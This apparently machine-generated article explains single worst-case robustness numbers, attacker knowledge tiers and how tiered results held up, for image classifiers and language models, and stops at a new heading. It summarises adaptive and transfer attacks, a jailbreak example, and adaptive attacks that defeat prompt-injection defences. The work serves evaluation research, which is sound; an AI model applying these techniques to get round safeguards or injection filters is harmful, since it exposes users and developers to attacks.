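# Graded and risk-weighted alternatives to a single worst-case robustness number

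## What a single worst-case number says and leaves out

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine learning system keeps giving correct or acceptable outputs when someone designs inputs to make it fail. Researchers first studied it in depth in image classifiers and later in large language models. They usually report one worst-case number, which is either the system's accuracy or the attacker's success rate under the strongest attack they could find within a stated set of allowed attacks. Critics propose graded reports, which give separate results for weaker and stronger attackers, or risk-weighted reports, which also account for the resources an attack takes, how likely it is and how much harm it does.

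An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. The best-known case comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They calculated whether slightly increasing or decreasing each colour value in a photograph of a panda would add to the error of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, then moved every value by the same tiny step in the harmful direction. The altered picture looks unchanged to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled the original a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy a gibbon with 99.3%, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018).

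A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model give help its developer wanted it to refuse. For example, if a model refuses to give guidance on building a phishing website but complies when the user adds an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's", the added instruction is a jailbreak.

### How testers compute the number

For classifiers the worst-case number is robust accuracy. Take $n$ test images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, and let $S(x_i)$ be the set of altered versions of image $x_i$ that the rules of the test allow. Then

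$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{x' \in S(x_i)} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x') = y_i\right].$$

The term in brackets is 1 if the model $f$ labels the altered image correctly and 0 otherwise. The minimum is therefore 1, and the image counts as robust, only if the model labels every allowed version correctly. $S$ commonly allows each colour value to change by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

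The counterpart for language models is the attack success rate, or ASR. Here $p_i$ is a harmful request, $A$ is the set of attacks (ways of rewriting the request), and $J$ is a judge, human or automated, that returns 1 if the response gives the attacker what he wanted:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{a \in A} J\big(f(a(p_i)),\, p_i\big).$$

With a single attack per request, there is no maximum to take, and the score is the share of test cases that succeed. *HarmBench* (2024), a widely used set of jailbreak tests, uses this form. The name "attack success rate" is a little misleading because, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, most studies count the share of goals the attacker reached rather than the share of individual attempts that worked.

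Nobody can evaluate the minimum in the first formula exactly on a realistic model. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 colour values, and if each can take 17 settings (unchanged, or up to 8 steps higher or lower), there are $17^{3072}$ versions to check. Testers instead run attack algorithms, which search for a version the model misclassifies but may miss it, so the figure they publish is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

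Suppose a classifier labels 100 unaltered test images correctly. Attack A finds a fooling version of 40 of them, so the testers report 60%. Attack B then fools the model on only 25 images, but all 25 are ones on which attack A failed. Sixty-five images now have a known fooling version, and the figure falls to 35%. Attack B alone would have given 75%, but it still lowers the combined figure because the formula takes the minimum separately for each image. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend this per-example reporting over quoting the result of the best single attack, although they add that the two figures are often close in practice.

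A third attack would lower the 35% if it fooled the model on an image that A and B had not broken, and would otherwise leave it unchanged, so 35% is an upper bound on true robustness. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof, known as a certificate, that no allowed change to a given image will fool the model, and most systems have no such proof. If someone certified 10 of the 100 images, true robustness would lie between 10% and 35%. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) describe the gap between the two bounds as significant even for image models, and expect the size of language models and the complexity of natural language to make it worse.

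Falls of this kind can be very large. The k-Winners-Take-All defence kept only the largest values in each layer of a network and set the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the input then made the outputs jump, which gave an attack algorithm no useful direction to follow. The defence's designers reported 50.0% robust accuracy for their best version on a standard set of small images. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) smoothed out the jumps by averaging over 20,000 random perturbations at each step of the search, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

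For language models the one-way property is weaker than it looks. A stronger attack can only raise the true ASR (the directions reverse), but the measured ASR also depends on the judge, and the judge can err either way. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected reading as

$$\mathbb{E}(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a judge that recognises 90% of successes and miscounts 30% of failures gives 0.60 on average. One that recognises 76% and miscounts 16% gives 0.46. Both judges are right 80% of the time. A published ASR is a bound on the truth only so far as somebody has checked the successes.

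### Why the field tests against the strongest attacker

Researchers began to look for the strongest possible attack after a series of defences proved weaker than claimed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences from one leading conference. All nine came with strong claims of robustness to a white-box attacker, who has the model's parameters and full knowledge of its defences. Seven of them worked by spoiling the gradient, the list of harmful directions that Goodfellow and colleagues had used on the panda. The weaknesses remained, but the standard search could no longer find them. Athalye and colleagues built searches that could, breaking six of the seven defences completely and the seventh in part. None of those six kept more than 9% accuracy. One of the two defences that did not depend on spoiled gradients, a method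 that trains the model on adversarial examples, kept 47%.

Carlini and colleagues turned that experience into a set of rules a year later. Testers should use adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence being tested, and should assume the attacker knows how that defence works. This assumption comes from cryptography, where designers keep the key secret but expect the method to leak. It is also practical, because a system that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands every less informed one, so one test covers them all. Carlini and colleagues dismissed testing only against an attacker unaware of the defence, calling success there a bare minimum with no bearing on how the defence would fare later.

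Researchers widely adopted the rules, but the problem remained. Tramèr and colleagues found that the share of new defences with an adaptive test rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet they broke all thirteen defences they picked from recent conferences. Many of the original testers had reused an attack adapted to an older defence.

Much the same then happened with defences for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (hidden instructions in a document or web page that a model reads while doing a task for somebody else). Most of the original papers had reported an ASR near zero, but adaptive attacks raised it above 90% for most of the defences. The ASR rose from 2% to 96% for MetaSecAlign, a model fine-tuned to ignore injected instructions,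 and from as little as 1% to more than 95% for two defences that reword the prompt. A filter called PIGuard did somewhat better, at 71%. Even these figures may overstate the defences' robustness. On a subset of cases that human attackers also tried in a contest, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the humans collectively succeeded every time.

This record is strong evidence that evaluations usually overstate robustness when developers choose the attacks themselves, but it does not show that the strongest attack is the only one worth reporting.

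### What one number settles without mentioning it

A system that holds against an attacker with full knowledge and ample computing power will also hold against amateurs, so a high worst-case robustness score makes a separate figure for them unnecessary. A low score does not show how the system fares against weaker attackers. An ASR of 95% under the strongest attack is compatible with a system that falls to anyone who tries and with one that stops all but a few specialists. The results of Nasr and colleagues put most tested defences near the low end.

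A single worst-case number measures a defence against only one kind of attacker. Some attackers can neither query nor inspect the target, some can only send it queries, and some have its parameters. The same defence can score differently against each. MELON, a defence that runs the model twice and compares its actions, let through 76% of attacks from a search run without any information about the defence, and 95% when the search was given a full description of it. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that filters are useful in practice because they block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Reporting only the ASR of their strongest attack leaves out that benefit.

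A single worst-case number also assumes one attack budget. Image tests state how far a colour value may move, but the search effort is meant to be unlimited. There is some reason for this, since Carlini and colleagues remark that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps of a search but not 1,000. With language models, the number of tries can decide the result. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 0.89 and another 0.31. The first got 392 responses per request and needed only one to succeed, while the second got a single response. A request with a 1% chance of working on each try succeeds at least once in 392 tries with probability $1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$. Chouldechova and colleagues also took 160 supposedly harmful requests from another study and sent them, unaltered, to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness of its output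 turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged a success. The original study had reported 31%, using a different judge and one try per request.

A single worst-case number can also hide differences in how hard models are to break. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical attacker who asks two models for a defamatory article. One complies on the first attempt and the other on the tenth, but the attack success rate (ASR) with a budget of ten attempts is 100% for both. Nasr and colleagues would not consider this a flaw in their own figures, because they wanted to learn whether a defence could be broken at all and deliberately set aside how hard it was to break.

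The number also depends on how success is defined. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on attacking language models and found that five developed their own definition of a harmful response and 23 gave none. They then applied eight automated judges to the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models. Depending on the judge, a model's ASR ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One judge rated Llama 2 more vulnerable (4.4% to 1.9%) and another rated Llama 3 more vulnerable (7.7% to 3.5%), but only the second gap was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A single human annotator found hardly any difference between the models. The choice of requests matters as much as the choice of judge. The 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues reused included questions such as how adult content creators manage their online presence, which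 a model can answer without breaking any obvious rule.

Finally, neither formula includes the probability of an attack or the loss it would cause. The minimum covers everything an attacker could do, however unlikely, and the average counts every failure equally. Athalye and colleagues noticed the second problem on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, where mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman counts as a full error, so they switched to attacks that must produce a particular wrong label. Carlini and colleagues touch on both problems. They note that a defender in malware detection may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless, and not about the opposite mistake. They also note that where attacks are very unlikely and the resulting errors do little harm, a defence that reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs even slightly may not be worth having, and a buyer can't tell from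 a worst-case number whether those conditions hold.

A single worst-case number has the advantage that others can prove it wrong. Carlini and colleagues insist that a defence come with a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, because without one nobody can say which experiment would contradict the claim. Once the threat model is fixed, anyone with a better attack can prove the published figure too high, and people regularly do. A report that splits the result among several attackers contains more claims to check, some of them about attackers the tester has deliberately weakened. If it also weights those attackers by how likely they are to appear, it contains claims that no attack on the model can refute. So we should ask whether each graded or risk-weighted scheme helps people make better decisions about deploying a system, and whether anyone can still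 prove it wrong.

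## Attacker tiers by knowledge and access

Anyone who reports robustness separately for several attackers has to define those attackers first. Most schemes sort them into tiers by what they know about the target and how they can interact with it. The tier labels are old and widely used, but researchers define them differently, and it isn't always possible to say which of two attackers is stronger.

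### The usual tiers

A no-box attacker can neither query nor inspect the target while preparing the attack. Schwinn and colleagues, citing Bose and colleagues (2020) among others, list this attacker alongside black-box, gray-box and white-box ones. *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to get malware past a victim's malware classifier but has no way to run that classifier. The attacker can still train or download another model that does the same job (a surrogate), find inputs that fool it, and send those to the target. This is called a transfer attack, and it can work because an input that fools one model often fools another, even one trained differently on different data.

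To imitate a no-box attacker, testers must build the surrogate from data and models that an outsider could get, and settle every detail of the attack before trying it on the target. If they run thirty transfer attacks on the target and report the best one, they have used feedback that a no-box attacker doesn't get.

A black-box attacker can query the target and see its outputs, but not its internals. The attacker can send the target many inputs, record its outputs, and train a surrogate model on the pairs, then craft adversarial inputs against the surrogate and use them on the target. This is called a transfer-based black-box attack, although many papers also use the name for attacks that never query the target. To simulate the version with queries, testers have to let the attacker label training data by querying the target, and count those queries.

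A query-based black-box attacker queries the target repeatedly, changing the input slightly after each response. If the target returns a confidence score for every possible label, he can nudge part of an image and see whether confidence in the correct label falls. With enough nudges, he can estimate the gradient that a white-box attacker could simply calculate. If the target returns only its final decision, most small nudges have no visible effect, so attackers usually start from an image that the target already misclassifies and move it towards the original while keeping the wrong label. To imitate either attacker, testers put the model behind an interface that passes on only the permitted outputs. They must also set a query limit, since some real attackers pay for each query or fear detection. Others face no limit, such as an attacker mentioned by Suya and colleagues who has the model on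 his own hardware, in an encrypted enclave that hides its parameters but allows unlimited queries.

A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and knows its defences. To imitate one, testers run their search for attacks on the complete system, including any filter or pre-processing step, and adapt it to each component. A gray-box attacker has only part of this information, so testers have to withhold the rest.

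### Grading what the attacker knows

Several researchers have replaced these labels with specific descriptions of what the attacker knows. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov (2014) separate knowledge of the features the classifier uses, its training data, and its learning algorithm. Knowledge of each can be high or low, which gives eight scenarios. Their target was PDFrate, an online service that estimated how likely a PDF file was to be malicious. It fed 202 features, such as the file's size and the length of the author's name, into a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer.

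Šrndić and Laskov tested the four scenarios in which the attacker knows the features, because they knew of no technique for the other four. Even this attacker could read only 135 of the features and change only 68, by inserting dummy content that PDF readers ignore. They took 100 malicious files, nearly all of which PDFrate scored at 100%, and disguised them in two ways. One method copied the features of a harmless file. The other followed the gradient of a local classifier towards a harmless score, which works with some classifiers but not with a random forest. An attacker without PDFrate's training data used a similar collection of files from other sources. An attacker who didn't know the algorithm used a support vector machine, another standard classifier. Šrndić and Laskov didn't query PDFrate until the disguised files were ready.

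| Scenario | What the attacker knows | Median PDFrate score after the better attack |
|---|---|---|
| F | Features | about 34% |
| FC | Features and algorithm | 37% |
| FT | Features and training data | 29% |
| FTC | Features, training data and algorithm | 28% |

Knowing some of the features lowered the median score from 100% to about 34%, and knowing everything else lowered it only another six points. Knowing the training data helped the attacker more than knowing the algorithm. In scenario FC, the attacker had a random forest like PDFrate's but had trained it on different files, so its scores were a poor estimate of PDFrate's. Its median score for his disguised files was 18%, while PDFrate's was 37%. When he had the right training data, the medians were 29% for his classifier and 28% for PDFrate. These results come from one classifier and 100 files, but they suggest that when testers imitate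 a partly informed attacker, their choice of substitute data can change the result considerably.

One weakness of the scheme is that its two levels are loosely defined. Šrndić and Laskov call knowledge high if the attacker can use it to substantial advantage, and they say there are no strict criteria. Two teams of testers could therefore put the same attacker in different scenarios.

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report: When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, describe the attacker with sets instead of levels. FAIL stands for features, algorithm, instances and leverage. If an input has features $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the first and last of these dimensions are

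$$R = \{x_i : x_i \text{ is readable}\}, \qquad W = \{x_i : x_i \text{ is writable}\}.$$

$R$ is the set of features the attacker knows, and $W$, his leverage, is the set he can change. In the PDFrate experiments, $R$ had 135 features and $W$ had 68. The algorithm dimension is the learning algorithm he uses for his surrogate, which may differ from the target's, and the instances dimension is the set of labelled training examples he has. Leverage is a separate dimension because knowing a feature doesn't help the attacker if he can't change it, and the features he can't change may cancel out the effect of the ones he can.

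Suciu and colleagues wanted to clear up confusion about what a black-box attacker knows. One earlier paper gave the attacker the target's full set of features, and another gave only the raw data. Suciu and colleagues also thought the usual labels were too coarse for commercial products. A malware detector may combine a publicly known architecture, private data from customers' machines, known features such as the system calls a program makes, and undisclosed features such as the program's reputation. For each dimension of their model, they supply questions to help testers decide what to withhold from the attacker, such as whether the developer could keep a feature secret and whether the attacker knows part of the training set. When they applied the model to an existing attack, the attack transferred less well than earlier work had suggested.

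This precision leads to a large number of possible attackers. Even with only three settings for each dimension, there are $3^4 = 81$ combinations, far more than anyone will test. A report based on FAIL therefore has to select a few attackers and justify the selection.

Both schemes grade knowledge of the classifier. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, grade knowledge of the defence. They examined ten detectors, which are additional checks meant to recognise adversarial images so that the system can reject them, and used three attackers:

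- The zero-knowledge attacker has the classifier but doesn't know that there is a detector. To imitate him, Carlini and Wagner ran a strong standard attack on the bare classifier and checked whether the detector noticed.
- The limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector he faces and how its developers trained it, but has neither the finished detector nor its exact training data. Carlini and Wagner trained a second detector in the same way on separate data of similar size and quality, attacked that, and transferred the results.
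- The perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector's parameters. For him, Carlini and Wagner wrote a new search objective for each defence, which rewarded images that fooled the classifier and the detector together. They found that the most obvious objective often made a detector look much stronger than it was.

Whether a defense appears to work can depend on how much the attacker knows. One detector caught 98.5% of zero-knowledge attacks on images of handwritten digits but no perfect-knowledge attacks.

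None of these levels specifies how far the attacker may alter the input or how long he may search. Schwinn and colleagues therefore define an attacker's capability by his knowledge, the constraints on his changes to the input, and the amount of computation he can use. They offer this as a way to compare threat models, not as a reporting format, but separating the three is useful in a report too. "White-box" describes only the attacker's knowledge, and white-box attackers can differ greatly in the other two. In most tests of language models, for example, the attacker may write almost any text he likes.

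Schwinn and colleagues also show that it is hard to give an attacker full knowledge of a language model. Outsiders can only query a proprietary model. If an attack that used to work stops working, they can't tell whether the developer improved the model or put a filter in front of it. Even when a developer publishes the parameters, outsiders often know little about the training data and the specific safety measures. So in many tests that researchers call white-box, the attacker lacks some of the knowledge that the definition requires.

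### "Gray-box" has no fixed meaning

Papers can give the same attacker different labels. Carlini and Wagner's zero-knowledge attacker has the classifier's parameters, as the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) states, and lacks only knowledge of the defence. *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022) calls this attacker a black-box adversary, whereas Carlini and Wagner use "black-box" for the limited-knowledge attack. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Score-Based Optimization*, Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023) describe a very similar attacker, who has full access to the classifier but knows nothing about the pre-processor that cleans images before they reach it. They call this attacker gray-box, but add that the method can also be seen as a transfer-based black-box attack with the bare classifier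 as the surrogate.

Other papers define the gray-box attacker's knowledge quite differently. In *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022), the attacker knows the model's structure and can query the model, but doesn't have its parameters. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) describes an attacker with limited knowledge of the model, such as its training data. Suciu and colleagues use "gray-box" to mean partial information about the learning algorithm.

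Vivek, Mopuri and Babu (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Training*, use "gray-box" for attacks that start from checkpoints, the copies of a model saved at intervals during training. In one version, the checkpoints come from the target's own training run, so the attacker has the right architecture and training procedure but outdated parameters. In the other, they come from a different network or training procedure. Vivek and colleagues concede that the second version differs little from an ordinary black-box attack, but call both gray-box.

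Li, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Robustness and Safety of 2D and 3D Deep Learning*, see no clear dividing line between the labels black-box, gray-box and white-box, and use gray-box for everything between the other two.

On a standard set of small images, Zhang and colleagues' defence kept 92% accuracy against gray-box attacks, which ignored the pre-processor, and 68% against a white-box attack adapted to it. The 92% does not apply to an attacker who can query the whole system, pre-processor included. Zhang and colleagues tested that attacker separately, with 1,280 queries. A reader who understood "gray-box" as Wei and colleagues do would think the 92% covered this attacker too. A report can avoid this confusion by listing what the gray-box attacker has and lacks.

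Named levels also vary in meaning between papers. Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge attacker knows enough to train a copy of the detector. In *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, the limited-knowledge attacker doesn't know the detector's architecture and has to guess it to train a copy. A detector that withstands this attacker might still fail against Carlini and Wagner's.

### When tiers form a ladder

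People who read a graded report will probably assume that the tiers run from weak to strong, so that a system that resists tier 3 also resists tiers 1 and 2. This holds under a simple condition. Call everything an attacker does, from studying his information to submitting an input, a procedure. Let $\Pi_k$ be the set of procedures open to tier $k$, and $s(\pi)$ the share of test cases on which procedure $\pi$ succeeds. The tier's true worst-case success is

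$$V_k = \max_{\pi \in \Pi_k} s(\pi).$$

If every attack procedure available to tier 1 is also available to tier 2 ($\Pi_1 \subseteq \Pi_2$), then true worst-case success cannot be lower in tier 2 than in tier 1 ($V_1 \le V_2$), because tier 2 attackers can also use tier 1's best procedure. The sets have to contain procedures rather than finished inputs, since any attacker could in principle submit the same altered image or prompt, but a less informed attacker lacks a way to find it.

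The condition usually holds when one attacker has everything another has and more, because he can ignore the extra. An attacker who sees confidence scores can look only at the top label. One who has the complete system can run it on his own machine and query it as a black-box attacker would. But the attack budget, the test cases and the definition of success must also be the same. Someone with the parameters and one hour on a laptop can't do everything that someone with a million queries can.

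Carlini and Wagner use the three levels of attacker knowledge to avoid unnecessary tests. A detector that misses the zero-knowledge attack fails at all three levels, because better-informed attackers can use the same attack. They argue that if the perfect-knowledge attack fails, the limited-knowledge attack will also fail. They therefore consider the limited-knowledge test interesting only when the zero-knowledge attack fails and the perfect-knowledge attack succeeds.

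Many pairs of attackers don't meet the condition. For example, a company might publish a language model's parameters and also sell access to the model with a filter in front of it. Anna has the parameters but knows nothing about the filter, so she can calculate which changes to a prompt make the model more likely to comply, but she can't tell whether the filter will block the result. Ben doesn't have the parameters but can send unlimited queries to the full product, so he can see what gets through, but he has to find his prompts by trial and error.

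Suppose Anna finds prompts that break the bare model on 90 of 100 harmful requests. She succeeds on 18 requests if the filter stops 80% of those prompts, and on 72 if it stops 20%. Ben can reword each prompt until it passes the filter, so he might succeed on 40 requests with the strict filter and 50 with the lax one. Ben is more dangerous than Anna if the filter is strict and less dangerous if it is lax, and the descriptions of the two attackers don't reveal which case applies. A third attacker with both the parameters and unlimited queries would be at least as strong as either.

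Šrndić and Laskov's scenarios are also only partly ordered. FTC contains the other three, and all of them contain F, but FT and FC can't be ranked because one attacker knows the training data and the other knows the algorithm. In their experiment on PDFrate, knowing the training data helped the attacker more, but that result doesn't follow from the definitions. When a report numbers such tiers from 1 to 4, a claim that a system is "robust up to tier 3" implies a full ranking that doesn't exist.

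### When a weaker attacker scores higher

As with any worst-case number, testers can estimate $V_k$ only from the attacks they ran, so the measured results can be in the wrong order even when each attacker can do everything the weaker ones can. If a weaker attacker has a higher measured success rate than a stronger one, and neither chance nor a miscount explains the difference, the testers have underestimated the stronger attacker.

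Sometimes a better-informed attacker does worse because the researchers didn't test the right attack. In the PDFrate table, the attacker in scenario FC did slightly worse (37%) than the attacker in scenario F (about 34%), although he knew more. The gradient method doesn't work on a random forest, so Šrndić and Laskov ran only the copying method in scenario FC. A real attacker in that position could have ignored what he knew about the algorithm, trained a support vector machine, and done as well as the attacker in scenario F.

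Some tiers have no good attack yet. Suya and colleagues reviewed 164 attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by query access, the detail of the target's answers, and the quality and quantity of the attacker's starting data. Most of the work was concentrated in a few combinations. One neglected combination was a target that returns confidence scores for only its top few labels. Suya and colleagues adapted methods from better studied settings and produced the best attack so far for such targets, but it still did worse than existing attacks that see only the final label. Publishing the top scores can't make a classifier safer than publishing no scores. The result shows how much a tier's figure depends on the work researchers have put into attacking it, so a high robust accuracy in a neglected tier deserves little trust.

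Suya and colleagues found a related mistake in papers that introduce new attacks. These papers sometimes gave the new attack more knowledge than the older attack they compared it with. In one case, Suya and colleagues gave the older attack surrogate models too, and the new attack was no longer better, which showed that its reported advantage came from the additional knowledge.

A wrong order, where the attacker who knows less does better, can also reveal hidden gradients, the fault that Athalye and colleagues found in seven defences. Vivek and colleagues tested models trained on adversarial images from Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step method. They attacked each finished model with images made from its own gradients, as a white-box attacker would, and then with images made from its earlier checkpoints. The finished models were less accurate on the images from the early checkpoints. Vivek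 and colleagues conclude that the one-step method produced weak attacks on the finished models because this kind of training had made their gradients a poor guide, not because the models were robust.

This is a problem for Carlini and Wagner's shortcut. If testers saw the white-box attack fail on such a model and skipped the weaker tiers because a less informed attacker must also fail, they would miss the evidence that their white-box attack was poor. The shortcut is valid for true worst-case success, but with measured success it is only as reliable as the strongest attack, so it is safer to run the weaker tiers anyway.

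Testers can correct the order afterwards by extending per-example reporting across tiers. They count a test case as broken in one tier if any attack from that tier, or from a tier it contains, has broken it. If a white-box attack fools a classifier on 20 of 100 images and a black-box attack fools it on 18 others, accuracy against the white-box attacker is at most 62%, not 80%. Vivek and colleagues similarly recommend reporting the lowest accuracy over all checkpoints. But the correction removes the sign that something was wrong with the white-box attack, so a careful report would include the separate figures too.

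With language models, the tiers are often in the wrong order, with black-box attacks succeeding more often than white-box ones. Gradient methods work less well on text than on images because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount and has to search through combinations of words. Schwinn and colleagues noted in early 2025 that automated attacks still did worse than people who write jailbreaks by hand, and often failed even on models without defences. Later that year, Nasr and colleagues also found that human attackers did better than their automated search. These human attackers needed no access to the model's parameters. Schwinn and colleagues point to one team that reached a success rate near 100% by combining handwritten prompts with automated search. This suggests that a white-box test of a language model should at least start from the best jailbreaks that black-box attackers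 have found.

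## How results reported by tier have held up

A defence that fails against a white-box attacker may still stop weaker ones, so researchers have published many results for weaker tiers. Later tests supported some of these results and showed others to be wrong by finding a better attack that needed no more knowledge or access than the tier allows. Other results were right for the attacker they assumed, but real attackers later gained more knowledge or access than the tier allows. Most of this evidence comes from tests of image classifiers between 2017 and 2023.

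### The 2017 competition

In 2017, Google Brain organised a contest between attacks and defences for NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules and results. Some entrants submitted programs that altered photographs, and others submitted classifiers that had to label the altered photographs correctly. The attack programs couldn't query or inspect the classifiers, and their designers didn't know which defences they would face. The attackers were therefore no-box, except that they received scores in three practice rounds.

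The organisers randomly set the largest allowed change to a colour value at 4, 8, 12 or 16 steps for each batch of 100 photographs, and each program had 500 seconds per batch. The final round had 107 defences, 91 attacks that aimed for any wrong label and 65 that aimed for a particular wrong label. The organisers used 5,000 photographs that the entrants had never seen.

They ranked the defences by average accuracy. After the contest, they also calculated each defence's accuracy against whichever attack hurt it most. If $\text{acc}(a)$ is the share of photographs that a defence labels correctly after attack $a$, and $A$ is the set of attacks, the two scores are

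$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\text{acc}(a), \qquad \text{worst} = \min_{a \in A}\ \text{acc}(a).$$

| Rank | Defence | Average accuracy | Accuracy against its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Denoiser | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | Random resizing and padding, then the baseline model | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 24 | Other random changes, then the baseline model | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Baseline model alone | 77.3% | 1.9% |

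The average gives every attack the same weight, and many of the attacks were weak. The best targeted attack succeeded 40% of the time, against 78% for the best untargeted one. A real attacker would test a few attacks on their own models and use a good one. A tier table that listed the winner at 95.3% against no-box attackers would therefore be misleading unless it labeled the figure an average. Even the worst-attack score overstates robustness, because it applies one attack to all 5,000 photographs instead of taking the worst result for each photograph.

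### A model that changed tiers

The baseline model came from Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. To stop the classifier from spoiling its own gradients during training, as Vivek and colleagues' models did, Tramèr and colleagues also trained it on adversarial images made from other, finished models, whose gradients it can't affect. They then attacked it with images made from models not used in training. Under the strongest of these transfer attacks, an undefended classifier mislabelled 44.4% of ImageNet photographs, one trained only on its own adversarial images mislabelled 34.5%, and the ensemble-trained one mislabelled 27.0%. The defence raised the error rate on unaltered photographs only slightly, from 19.6% to 20.2%.

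In the contest's first practice round, this model came first out of 70, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. Tramèr and colleagues then published its parameters. In the final round its average accuracy fell to 77.3%, and one attack reduced it to 1.9%. Attackers could now calculate gradients on the model itself, and the winning attack did so using the model together with seven others. Attacks had also improved between the rounds, so publication may not explain the whole fall. But Tramèr and colleagues had already reported that their method did not withstand the stronger white-box attacks, so a low score was to be expected once the parameters were public.

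The first-round figure was correct for attackers without the parameters, but after publication every attacker could use them. A black-box entry in a tier table applies only while certain things remain secret, and the table should name them. The defence that came 24th shows how much one remaining secret can matter. It made random changes to inputs before passing them to the same public model, and no attack in the contest brought it below 53.6%, including those that targeted the model with full knowledge of its parameters.

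### Better transfer attacks

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, tested the contest's two best defences with white-box attacks. The winning defence was a denoiser, a network that tries to remove adversarial changes from an image before the classifier sees it. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, had trained it on 14 kinds of attack. Their "white-box" test used images made to fool the classifier without the denoiser. Uesato and colleagues measured 75% accuracy when they repeated that test with changes of at most 2 steps, but 0% when they attacked the denoiser and the classifier together. The second-placed defence's accuracy fell from 36% to less than 1% when the attack averaged over the defence's random resizing and padding.

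Uesato and colleagues concluded that much of the reported progress in white-box robustness was "illusory", but they counted the denoiser and ensemble adversarial training as real progress against black-box attackers. Their white-box results couldn't contradict this, because those attacks relied on access that the contest had ruled out.

Members of the two leading teams soon developed better attacks for the contest's tier. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) attacked three of the top defences and three official baselines. Their attack succeeded 73.0% of the time on average, compared with 66.4% for the contest's winning attack.

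In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) noticed that defended classifiers base their decisions on different parts of an image than ordinary classifiers do, so an attack tuned to an ordinary classifier often fails against them. To make the attack depend less on exact positions, they averaged the gradient over slightly shifted copies of the image. They calculated the attack on four undefended classifiers and tested the resulting images on eight defences, changing each pixel value by at most 16 steps. The table shows how often this attack and three older ones succeeded.

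| Attack | Ensemble-trained model | Denoiser | Random resizing and padding | Average over eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step method | 13.4% | 4.9% | 13.8% | 21% |
| Method of the contest's winning attack | 32.8% | 38.6% | 32.8% | 46% |
| Randomly resized copies (2018) | 45.9% | 57.7% | 51.7% | 62% |
| Randomly resized and shifted copies (2019) | 78.0% | 82.6% | 81.4% | 82% |

None of these attacks used queries or a defence's parameters, so the defences' claims failed within their own tier. The ensemble-trained model had an error rate of 27.0% under the strongest transfer attack its designers tried and 78.0% under the 2019 attack, though the two tests used different photographs. Tramèr and colleagues also proved a limit on the error that future attackers could cause, but it covers only attackers who are not "much stronger", on average, than those used in training.

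Most of the differences between the defences also disappeared. Success rates across the eight defences ranged from 45.9% to 82.5% with the 2018 attack, and from 78.0% to 84.8% with the 2019 attack. Anyone who had used the earlier figures to choose the most robust defence would have gained little. When one new attack works on so many defences, every other entry in that tier needs a new test, including those for defences the attack's designers didn't try.

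One reservation about this result is that Dong and colleagues chose the size and weighting of the shifts by comparing success rates on the defences they were attacking, and a strict no-box attacker doesn't get that feedback. In a trial with a single undefended classifier, the success rate against one of the defences was 32.6% of images with one weighting and 46.9% with another. But now that the settings are public, a no-box attacker can use them against similar defences without any feedback.

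### Attackers who train a copy

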